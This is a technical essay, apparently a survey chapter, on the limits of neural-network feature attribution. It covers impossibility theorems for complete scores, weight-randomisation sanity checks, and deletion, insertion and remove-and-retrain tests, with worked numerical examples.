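Suppose two models each take a single input $t$, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input to be explained. The first model outputs $t$ and the second outputs $3t - 2t^2$. Both output 0 at $t = 0$ and 1 at $t = 1$, so any complete method must give $t$ a score of 1 in both models. But the second model's slope is $3 - 4t$, which is −1 at $t = 1$, so increasing $t$ slightly from there raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

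Integrated gradients covers the whole curve. The output of $3t - 2t^2$ rises to 1.125 at $t = 0.75$ and then falls by 0.125 as $t$ reaches 1. The integral adds these changes to get 1, so the score doesn't show that the output fell. If $t$ is a signal in an early layer and the function is everything the network does with it afterwards, the method includes all the downstream processing, but a single score can't describe that processing.

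Other functions cause trouble for other questions:

| Function | Complete score | Slope at 1 | Change in output from $t = 1$ to $t = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| $3t - 2t^2$ | 1 | −1 | −0.12 |
| $\min(2t, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $4t - 4t^2$ | 0 | −4 | −0.44 |

Small changes to $t$ at the input don't affect $\min(2t, 1)$, even though the score is 1. The function $4t - 4t^2$ depends strongly on $t$, but its value is the same at 0 and at 1, so the score is zero. The dummy axiom guarantees that an unused feature gets a score of zero, but a feature with a score of zero may still strongly affect the output. An auditor who took a zero for an applicant's age as proof that a lending model doesn't use age could be badly wrong.

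### The theorem on random guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a general theorem about this kind of ambiguity. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, and assumes that the model belongs to a "moderately rich" class. They frame the use of scores as a hypothesis test. A user must use the scores to decide which of two claims about the model is true, for example whether raising a feature slightly will raise or lower the output. The user may apply any decision rule, including a randomized one.

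Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Its sensitivity is the probability of detecting a fall, for whichever model with a falling output is hardest to detect. Its specificity is the probability of correctly reporting a rise, again for the hardest model. Somebody who ignores the scores and says "fall" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, which add up to 1. The theorem says that no rule based on the scores can do better:

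$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The proof builds two models that behave differently near the input but have identical scores. Take a model that is a sum of functions of one feature each, $f(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$. Linearity requires the score of feature $j$ to be the one it would get if $g_j$ were the whole model. Completeness then fixes that score at $g_j(x_j) - g_j(x'_j)$, where $x'$ is the baseline. With a single baseline, the score depends only on the values of $g_j$ at $x_j$ and $x'_j$, so one can choose any behaviour for $g_j$ close to $x_j$ and then adjust the function farther away to get the desired score. With a spread of baseline values, as in SHAP, the adjustment has to produce the right average of $g_j$ over those values instead.

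Now let one model rise and the other fall near the input, and leave the remaining features alone. The user sees the same list of scores for both models, so says "fall" with the same probability $p$ for both. The specificity can't exceed $1 - p$ and the sensitivity can't exceed $p$, which gives the inequality.

The richness condition ensures that the class contains such functions. A linear model, by contrast, has the same slope everywhere. Lundberg and Lee note that, with independent features, the SHAP score of feature $j$ in a linear model is its coefficient times $x_j - E[x_j]$, so dividing by that difference recovers the coefficient. Integrated gradients also gives the right direction if the output is known to only rise or only fall as the feature increases.

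A complete score can give the wrong direction even when the model has only two linear pieces. For example, a very small network can compute $3t - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.5)$, which rises from 0 at $t = 0$ to 1.5 at $t = 0.5$ and then falls to 1 at $t = 1$. At $t = 1$ the complete score is 1, but the slope is −1. A larger class of models is needed only to make scores fail on every possible question. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) plays down the theorem as the unsurprising observation that a linear summary can't capture a highly non-linear model with many linear pieces. It has its own impossibility result, for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and responds to it by scoring groups of features together.

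The theorem limits what anyone can infer from scores that satisfy both completeness and linearity. The two axioms are compatible, since integrated gradients satisfies both, although Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Giving up the axioms doesn't make a method faithful either. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores the representations and weights of language models by learning which to keep when only a limited number can be kept. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change what the method keeps, because that depends only on the differences between scores. The scores therefore have no meaningful sum, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Experiments are needed to tell whether they are accurate. The plain gradient isn't complete either. It gives the exact slope, 1 for $t$ and −1 for $3t - 2t^2$, but doesn't measure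 how far the output has moved from the baseline.

### Tasks and direct evaluation

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three uses of attribution. The most general is describing a model's local behaviour. The second is algorithmic recourse, which means telling people how to change an unwelcome decision. If a refused applicant learns that income had a score of 1, they will probably assume that more income would help, but with a model like $3t - 2t^2$ it would make things worse. The third is checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the background of a photograph. With a function like $4t - 4t^2$, a user could miss this reliance because the feature gets a score of zero even though the output depends on it.

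The theorem is about the hardest models in a class, so it doesn't show that trained networks are often ambiguous in this way. But the preprint version, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), notes that researchers had already observed many failures of interpretability methods, so the constructed functions aren't the only reason for doubt. How often a given network's scores mislead people will depend on the task and on how far from the input they want to look.

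Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead to state the task precisely and then run the model many times. In the example above, two runs of each function are enough to show the direction of change. As $t$ goes from 0.9 to 1.1, the function $t$ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, while $3t - 2t^2$ falls from 1.08 to 0.88. Real questions usually involve a range of changes to several features, so one samples many altered inputs and counts how often the output moves in the direction of interest. They report that this can outperform many more complicated attribution methods.

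It can take a lot of compute, because each new question needs its own set of runs. The results also apply only to the question the user asked, so they are of little help to someone who doesn't yet know which feature to suspect. I think the best remaining reason to use attribution scores on these tasks is to choose a feature to test, provided that somebody then runs the test.

### Change from a baseline

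Supporters of these methods can reply that the scores were never meant to describe local behaviour. Lundberg and Lee present SHAP values as explaining how to get from the average output to the output for a given input. On this reading, 1 is the correct score for both $t$ and $3t - 2t^2$, and a reader who takes it for a slope is mistaken.

This defence is right about what the scores mean, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* shows that the scores from a complete method could hardly mean anything else. Suppose a feature must also score zero whenever the function is flat in that feature near the input. For $\min(2t, 1)$, the score would have to be 0 under this rule and 1 under completeness, so no method can satisfy both.

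But the defence greatly limits what we can learn from the scores. With a single feature, the score is only the difference between two outputs, which anyone can get by running the model twice. With several features that interact, the total is still a fact about the network, but how it is divided among them depends on the choice of axioms, as the different answers for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ showed. The defence also excludes some of the uses that made the methods popular. Lundberg and Lee hoped that explanations would show how to improve a model, which usually requires knowing what would happen if something changed. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal effects and warn that confusing the two is a major source of misinterpretation when the stakes are high.

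### Rankings of correlated features

People often use only the order of the scores and ignore their size. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a result about these rankings, and the difficulty it identifies comes from retraining the model, not from inference about a single one. The proof concerns three properties of a ranking of features by their overall importance in a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values. A ranking is faithful if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ the larger importance, stable if it is the same for every model in the class, and complete if it orders every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to scores adding up to the output.

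The proof assumes that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, the class contains one model that gives more importance to $j$ and another that gives more to $k$. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models.

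This theorem nearly restates its assumption, and it doesn't require either model to be accurate. A second theorem addresses accuracy. Suppose that swapping two features leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged, and that for every model in the class, the class also contains the version with those two inputs swapped. Then the swapped model has the same expected error as the original, with the importances exchanged. For example, if two equally noisy thermometers measure the same room, a model that weights them 0.8 and 0.2 predicts as well as one that weights them 0.2 and 0.8, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model or its ranking.

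This requires much more than correlation. Caraker and colleagues give income and the ratio of debt to income as an example from lending, but these features are not interchangeable like the two thermometers, however strongly they correlate, because one may predict default better. Their claim that ranking such a pair amounts to a coin flip therefore holds only when the features play symmetric roles.

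In their tests on artificial data, two separately trained models disagreed about the order of a correlated pair 16% to 19% of the time, well below the 50% of a coin flip. Averaging the importances over 25 models reduced this to between 3% and 4%. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, the disagreement was still 29.8% with 25 models and reached zero only with 50. They found some instability in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Most of the detailed results concern gradient-boosted decision trees, and for neural networks they claim the effect only when training happens to favour one feature in a group.

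The paper is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers, with no sign so far of peer review. The researchers checked the central proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and found two inconsistencies in their original assumptions while doing so. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real models. The paper also misreports Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is another reason for some caution.

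Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values, so an unstable ranking may still be faithful to the model that produced it. Their averaged ranking shows which features models of this kind tend to use, with interchangeable features tied. Someone investigating a deployed model's decision needs that model's own scores, even if retraining would have reversed the ranking.

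## Tests that randomise the network

A heatmap is supposed to describe one particular trained network. Replacing the network's weights with random numbers erases what it learned, so a heatmap that reflects that learning should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another name for a heatmap of attribution scores). It needs only two heatmaps and a way to compare them, whereas proofs about backward rules need a formula for each method.

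### Random weights

In the main version, cascading randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues reset the output layer to random weights, then the layer before it as well, and so on down to the input. In another version, they randomised one layer and left the rest trained. They applied both to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 steps, and to small networks trained on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They compared the maps using both SSIM and a similarity measure based on edge directions. They also computed the rank correlation of the scores, both with their signs and on absolute values.

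Guided backpropagation's scores barely changed in any of the networks, although the bug that Sixt and colleagues found had exaggerated this result. The plain gradient changed a lot. Adebayo and colleagues judged that GradCAM, which adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients, also passed the test. That result depends on how similarity is measured, because on Inception v3 GradCAM's SSIM was close to guided backpropagation's, near the top of the range.

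For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. In a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible after many blocks had random weights, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so when the background pixels around a digit are zero, even a random gradient produces a picture of the digit. The later layers determine which strokes count for or against a class, and a display of absolute values hides this. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the test if one keeps the signs.

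### Random labels and edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the small networks on the shuffled labels to over 95% accuracy. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, they can't explain the relation between images and labels. The gradient maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and the integrated gradients maps changed sign in many places but kept the digit's shape. Since training on shuffled labels alters every layer, this test can't separate the effect of the later layers from that of the earlier ones.

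An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Its pictures looked very similar to those of guided backpropagation, and they often highlighted the parts of an object that a person would expect a classifier to use. Adebayo and colleagues trace the similarity to convolution, using a network with a single 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. Each pixel feeds into nine neighbouring units, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to the active ones. In a uniform region, the same neighbouring units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the set of active units changes, and so does the gradient. The gradient therefore outlines the edges even when the weights are random.

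### Dependence on the data

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images could have produced these results. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network should. The maps for the two networks then agree even if the method is faithful to both.

They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained model has learned and which images the experimenter tests it on. To estimate the effect of the model on the map, one should therefore compare maps within each task and average over tasks:

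$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random model. Adebayo and colleagues included only natural tasks in this sum, and Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones. In one artificial task, half of the digits had their bottom half deleted, and the network had to tell whether an image was intact. On intact digits, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from the random network's map.

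Another experiment used pairs of small ImageNet pictures placed side by side, one from each of two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label depended only on the picture from the first group. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, reached an accuracy of about 0.77 after fine-tuning on this task. For the fine-tuned network, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, but for a random network and for the original network before fine-tuning, they highlighted both pictures.

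The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. It is weaker evidence that the maps depend on the later layers, because the trained and random networks differed in every layer and changes in the early ones could account for the new maps. It also doesn't show that guided backpropagation is reliable on ordinary photographs. If the map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, a user can't tell from it whether the network has learned anything, even if the map is right.

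### Noise and signals that survive

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. They blurred the highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how much the confidence of three classifiers fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient or integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation does much worse than either under randomisation. Several members of the group had helped to develop LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their two explanations for the conflict don't depend on that interest.

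One explanation is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated patches have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor tiny. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Partial noise helps as well. Suppose every map is the same fixed pattern plus independent noise of equal variance. Two such maps have a correlation of only 0.5, although the pattern hasn't changed at all. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary from pixel to pixel much like noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity may come from this.

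The other explanation is that the network itself changes less than one might expect. Write it as $g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$, where $\phi$ is the part that keeps its trained weights and $\theta_R$ are the random weights above it. If $\phi$ ignores a pixel, no choice of $\theta_R$ can make the output depend on that pixel. In an extreme case, $\phi$ might pass on only the sum $x_1 + x_2$ of two inputs. The gradient is then

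$$g'(x_1 + x_2)\,(1, 1)$$

so after rescaling it always gives the two inputs equal scores, whatever the later layers do. It fails the test, yet it is the exact gradient of every one of these networks. Binder and colleagues saw a milder version in VGG-16. When they randomised everything after layer 12, LRP still gave little relevance to the surface of a lake or to grass, and those areas already counted for little in layer 12's activations.

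Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. Binder and colleagues consider a neuron that combines a group of large inputs with a group of small ones, using random weights centred on zero. They prove that the chance of the small group contributing more than the large one follows the tail of a Cauchy distribution. For two groups of equal size in which every large input is ten times every small one, the formula gives about 3% when the large group's contribution is positive. Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. In ResNet-34, randomising a single layer in the last block left the logits strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have misdescribed the network. The LRP map hardly changed.

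Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should depend on the weights. They recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass by how much their maps change.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their smooth version adds noise to the input 50 times and averages the resulting maps before comparing them, so that random variation cancels out. It also randomises the network from the input upwards. On ImageNet, the gradient-based methods looked considerably worse after averaging, while guided backpropagation and z-plus hardly changed, which supports the complaint about noise. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

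Their efficient version drops the comparison of maps. It sorts each map's scores into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and reports how much the entropy rises once every layer is random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

with $e$ the original map and $\hat e$ the map of the random network. A random network should give a less orderly map, so a larger rise counts as better. Under this measure guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient, the reverse of the original result. No method was best across the four combinations of network and dataset. A purely random map, which ought to come last, sometimes beat GradCAM, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input) or a version of LRP by a small margin.

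The histogram also leaves out the position of each score, so if randomisation only moved the scores to different pixels, the map would be unrecognisable but $q$ would be zero. Hedström and colleagues checked reliability separately, by testing whether each version's results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. They scored this from 0 to 1, and no version came close to 1. The efficient version scored 0.740 and the original 0.600 in one MNIST comparison, but the scores were 0.651 and 0.650 in the corresponding comparison on VGG-16.

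Both revisions remove the property that made the cascading test useful for studying downstream processing. Randomising from the top down changes only the later layers at each step, whereas randomising from the bottom up, or all at once, also changes the early layers. A z-plus map that contained no information about the last layers would still change, because its pattern depends on the early weights. Hedström and colleagues report that the attributions from every method they tested changed to some degree, so every method passed the yes-or-no version of the test. Some of those methods could still be entirely insensitive to the last layers.

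### Object detectors and transformers

The network's design can matter more than the attribution method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without averaging over noisy inputs, on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored the maps by eye on 15 detections. All four methods got 7 points on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation got 1 point and integrated gradients got 5.

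EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation is just the gradient there, and its good score is not evidence about the ReLU rule that makes it fail on other networks. On Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM even though the grid had moved. Padmanabhan and colleagues are also inconsistent in their conclusions, stating in one place that Faster R-CNN fails the test and in another that all the methods pass it for detectors.

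*Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection* applied the test to a detector with a convolutional backbone and a transformer on top.

This 2023 paper reports meaningless maps when both the backbone and the transformer have random weights. With a trained backbone and a random transformer, the maps were very noisy but still highlighted some relevant objects. The paper takes this as evidence that the maps depend on the transformer, which seems fair. Strong signals surviving from the backbone would explain the remaining highlights.

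A transformer designed for interpretability shows why some of this similarity is unavoidable. In HiT, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built for image classification, each image patch $p$ contributes a vector $u_p$ to a sum, and the final layer multiplies the sum by a vector $w$ for the class. The patch's score is $w \cdot u_p$, and the scores add up to the logit. Now replace $w$ with independent random numbers of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected square of the score is

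$$E\big[(w \cdot u_p)^2\big] = \sigma^2 \lVert u_p \rVert^2$$

so patches with long vectors tend to get large scores under any final layer. A comparison of absolute values would find the maps similar, although each map correctly divides up its own network's logit.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies the test to a method for explaining embeddings, the vectors with which a network represents its inputs. For a comparison of a bee with a fly, the rank correlation with the original map was between −0.10 and 0.28 as the layers were shuffled from the top down. Shuffling one particular layer alone left a correlation of 0.92. The method might fail to capture that layer's role, or the network's output might barely depend on that layer. Measuring how much the output changes would help to distinguish these explanations.

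### Passes and failures

*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, describes the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet.

The textbook gives SmoothGrad as an example of a method that passes, since its map turns into a noisy edge detector as the weights become random. Passing is not sufficient to show that a method is correct. Reversing the sign of every score in a gradient map leaves all the similarities between maps unchanged, so the reversed method passes exactly when the gradient does, even though it gets the direction of every effect wrong. The example of $x_1 + x_2$ also shows that passing is necessary for a correct method only where the random weights change how the output depends on the inputs.

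An attribution method can fail the cascading test while the early layers still have their trained weights. If the output's dependence on the inputs has changed substantially but the signed map is the same up to scale, the map contains almost no information about how the later layers used the signal in that image. It is therefore unsuitable for finding a fault in those layers or for checking whether they cancel a signal that the early layers detected.

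Such a failure doesn't show that the highlighted pixels are unimportant, since the trained network may well use them. It also doesn't show that the method would ignore the later layers of every other network. High similarity alone shows even less, because skip connections, discarded signs or a checkerboard pattern can all produce it.

The evidence is stronger for z-plus and related rules. Sixt and colleagues also found the loss of information without changing the network's weights, so activations that survive randomisation can't explain it.

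## Tests that remove inputs

Removal tests change the input to a trained network without changing the network itself. If an attribution method correctly identifies which pixels or words matter, removing the highest-scoring ones should change the output more than removing others. Each altered input goes through the whole network, so the result includes the effects of the later layers.

### Deletion, insertion and their versions for text

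*RISE* (2018) introduced the two best-known tests for images, along with an attribution method of the same name. The deletion test replaces pixels with a baseline value, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots the probability of the class as the image disappears. If the scores are good, the curve drops quickly and the area under it is small. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

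For text, researchers often use two measures from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven language datasets. Let $r$ be the highest-scoring words in a text $x$, and let $f$ be the probability of the predicted class. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the output falls when the words with the highest attribution scores are removed, so it should be large. Sufficiency is how much the output falls when only those words are kept, so it should be small.

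Suppose the early layers of a network add 6, 5, 3 and 2 to a running sum when features 1, 2, 3 and 4 are present, and a later layer subtracts whatever feature 1 added. With all four features, the output is 10. A method that stops before the later layer gives the features scores of 6, 5, 3 and 2. A method that includes the later layer gives them 0, 5, 3 and 2, so it ranks feature 1 last.

| Test | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 2, 3, 4, 1 |
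|---|---|---|
| Output after each deletion | 10, 5, 2, 0 (sum 17) | 5, 2, 0, 0 (sum 7) |
| Output after each insertion | 0, 5, 8, 10 (sum 23) | 5, 8, 10, 10 (sum 33) |
| Comprehensiveness of the top two | 5 | 8 |
| Sufficiency of the top two | 5 | 2 |

The sums stand in for the areas under the curves. The order that accounts for the later layer does better on all four tests. The tests use only the order, however, so a method could give feature 2 a score of 500 and do just as well.

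### Unfamiliar inputs

Now suppose that feature 1 is present in every training input. A later layer that subtracts whatever feature 1 added and one that always subtracts 6 then give the same output on all the training data, so training can't distinguish them. But with the layer that always subtracts 6, deleting feature 1 lowers the output from 10 to 4. The deletion sums become −7 for the first order and 1 for the second, so the first order scores better. The result depends on how the network responds to an input unlike any in its training data.

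*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a model can be built to exploit this. The paper adds a detector that recognises texts with missing words and changes the model's output only for those texts. On a dataset about clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of random attribution scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's accuracy measure stayed at 58.2. Without the detector, the three real attribution methods reached only 0.13 to 0.16.

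Deletion is less exposed to the problem than insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the real image and at first stays close to it, whereas insertion starts from a black one. Maps that pick out a few decisive spots do best on deletion, while more spread-out maps that include secondary evidence do better on insertion. As the paper's own maps became finer, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340.

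### Removing and retraining

One remedy is to train a network on altered images, so that the altered test images resemble its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called this approach ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They used a trained network to compute scores for every training and test image, then replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, altering between 10% and 90% of each image. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop in accuracy means the scores are better.

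The experiments used ResNet-50 on three datasets: ImageNet, one of bird species and one of food dishes. Testing 18 versions of the attribution methods required 540 altered datasets and five newly trained networks for each. The controls were a random ranking of the pixels and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

With a random 90% of the pixels removed, the original ImageNet network was right only 0.5% of the time, but a retrained one reached 63.53%, compared with 76.68% on intact images. Most of the information about the class therefore remained, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

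The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every fraction of inputs removed. SmoothGrad did no better than random. Only two of its variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients.

The test also failed to separate methods that largely leave out the later layers, such as guided backpropagation, from methods that include them, such as integrated gradients. With 90% of the pixels removed, the best and worst of the three basic methods were at most 5.17 percentage points apart on any dataset. On the bird photographs, applying SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad to guided backpropagation gave the best results.

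*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated the test on CIFAR-10, and the two methods were again in the same group. Accuracy didn't drop for either until 70% of the pixels were removed. GradCAM was among the methods that did better.

#### The data or the model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test isn't the one that produced the scores. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds, that is weaker evidence that the original network didn't need those pixels. When an image contains the same information twice and the original network uses only one copy, removing that copy ruins its prediction, but a new network can learn to use the other.

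Their demonstration on artificial data has this problem. They generated 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model by least squares. When they deleted the 12 uninformative features first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, but with retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they started deleting the informative ones. They conclude that a terrible ranking wrongly passes the test if the model isn't retrained.

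But all 16 features also share a random disturbance, roughly ten times as large as the signal. A least-squares model cancels it by subtracting some features from others. It gives the 12 uninformative features weight for this purpose, so the original model depends on them. A model retrained without them can cancel the disturbance using only the four informative features. The ranking is therefore a very poor guide to which features hold information about the label, but a better guide to which features the original model uses.

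#### Blurred maps

Removal and retraining also favours certain shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it can't add anything about the network. In terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another,

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

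where $X$ is the image, $A$ the original map, $\tilde{A}$ the blurred one, and $Z$ the network together with the attribution method.

Song and colleagues prove that a map can lose all its information about $Z$ and still do better on the test. In their example, the label equals the first of two random binary features, and $Z$ determines which feature the map ranks highest. A processing step then replaces both possible maps with one that always ranks the first feature highest. The new map contains no information about $Z$, but the test now always deletes the one feature that predicts the label. The step favors that feature only by chance, so the example proves only that such cases can occur.

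In their experiments on three image datasets, Gaussian blurring lowered the average retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It did the same in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant meant to prevent the shape of the removed region from revealing the class. Some of these differences were small. Blurring might also have helped for a legitimate reason, by averaging out noise before the test picks the top pixels. The inequality doesn't rule this out because it applies to the whole map.

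Their comparison of two random controls is harder to dismiss. They removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Neither control uses the network to choose which pixels to remove, so the test strongly favours maps that select solid regions. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. Part of the two methods' success may therefore be due to the shape of the regions they removed.

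### The choice of baseline

Without retraining, the result depends on what replaces the removed pixels, known as the baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ranked more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 by their deletion scores, using different baselines that included random noise, constant colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed so much between baselines that a researcher could choose a baseline to favour a particular method.

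This happens even in a linear model. For example, $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ outputs 8 at the input $(1, 5)$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, so the best deletion order starts with $x_2$. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give this order, and Picard and colleagues prove that these methods get the best possible deletion score for any linear model with a zero baseline.

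Another way to "remove" a feature is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to it. On average, this raises the output by half the feature's weight, 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, regardless of the feature's value. Picard and colleagues state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank features by weight, are optimal in this case, but the reverse order follows from their argument. Starting with the larger weight gives outputs of 9.5 and 10, compared with 8.5 and 10 when starting with the smaller. The error doesn't affect their main point, because the best order now depends only on the weights, not on the input.

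The two baselines test different things, so this is not a contradiction. A method can do well or badly depending on how closely its way of representing a missing input matches the test's.

Insertion gave much more stable rankings for ResNet-50, but probably for a bad reason. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that the network represented very differently from any training image. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion favours whichever method takes the fewest steps to reach an image that the network represents more like its training images. Most of the deletion score came from more ordinary images. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a more stable measure, but the resulting rankings still depended on the baseline.

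Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information without making the image too unusual. Every standard baseline they tried involved a trade-off between these two goals. Generative models can replace the removed part of an image with something realistic, but they may put back the information the test was meant to remove. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generator that fills in the background will probably add more snow.

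One proposed alternative to the standard baselines is to optimise an image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are zero, so that the last layer receives no information from the image. This gave a better compromise than the standard baselines. However, what counts as "absent" then depends on the network, so results for two networks no longer rely on the same replacement.

### Different amounts of retained text

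Some newer tests for language models use the size of each score as well as the order. They keep each word with a probability equal to its score, which must lie between 0 and 1, and zero out the vectors of the other words. "Soft sufficiency" is the share of the damage from blanking the whole input that keeping these words prevents. "Soft comprehensiveness" instead removes each word with a probability equal to its score and measures the damage.

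In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that soft sufficiency unfairly favors methods with higher average scores. On film reviews with the language model Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores got a higher soft sufficiency, 0.132 compared with 0.089, even though they contain no information about the model.

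Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected fraction $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 keep 1.16 words out of four on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which are in the same order but keep 1.8 words on average. Repeating the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a curve, and the area under it is the final result.

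After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, another language model, but they still beat at least two established methods on comprehensiveness on each model. Most methods did better than random only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need context to do the task or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. The attribution method they introduced with the test had the best average comprehensiveness on both models but not the best sufficiency.

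They also offer a version of the test that separates two kinds of downstream response. Normally, the attention weights change when words are removed, so the model may take its information from elsewhere. In this version, the weights stay at the values they had for the full text, and only the content of the removed words disappears. The difference between the two versions resembles the difference between total and direct effects, although the MLP layers can still respond in both. Zeroing a word's vector may also produce something unlike any real text, and controlling the amount that remains doesn't change that.

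### Training on missing inputs

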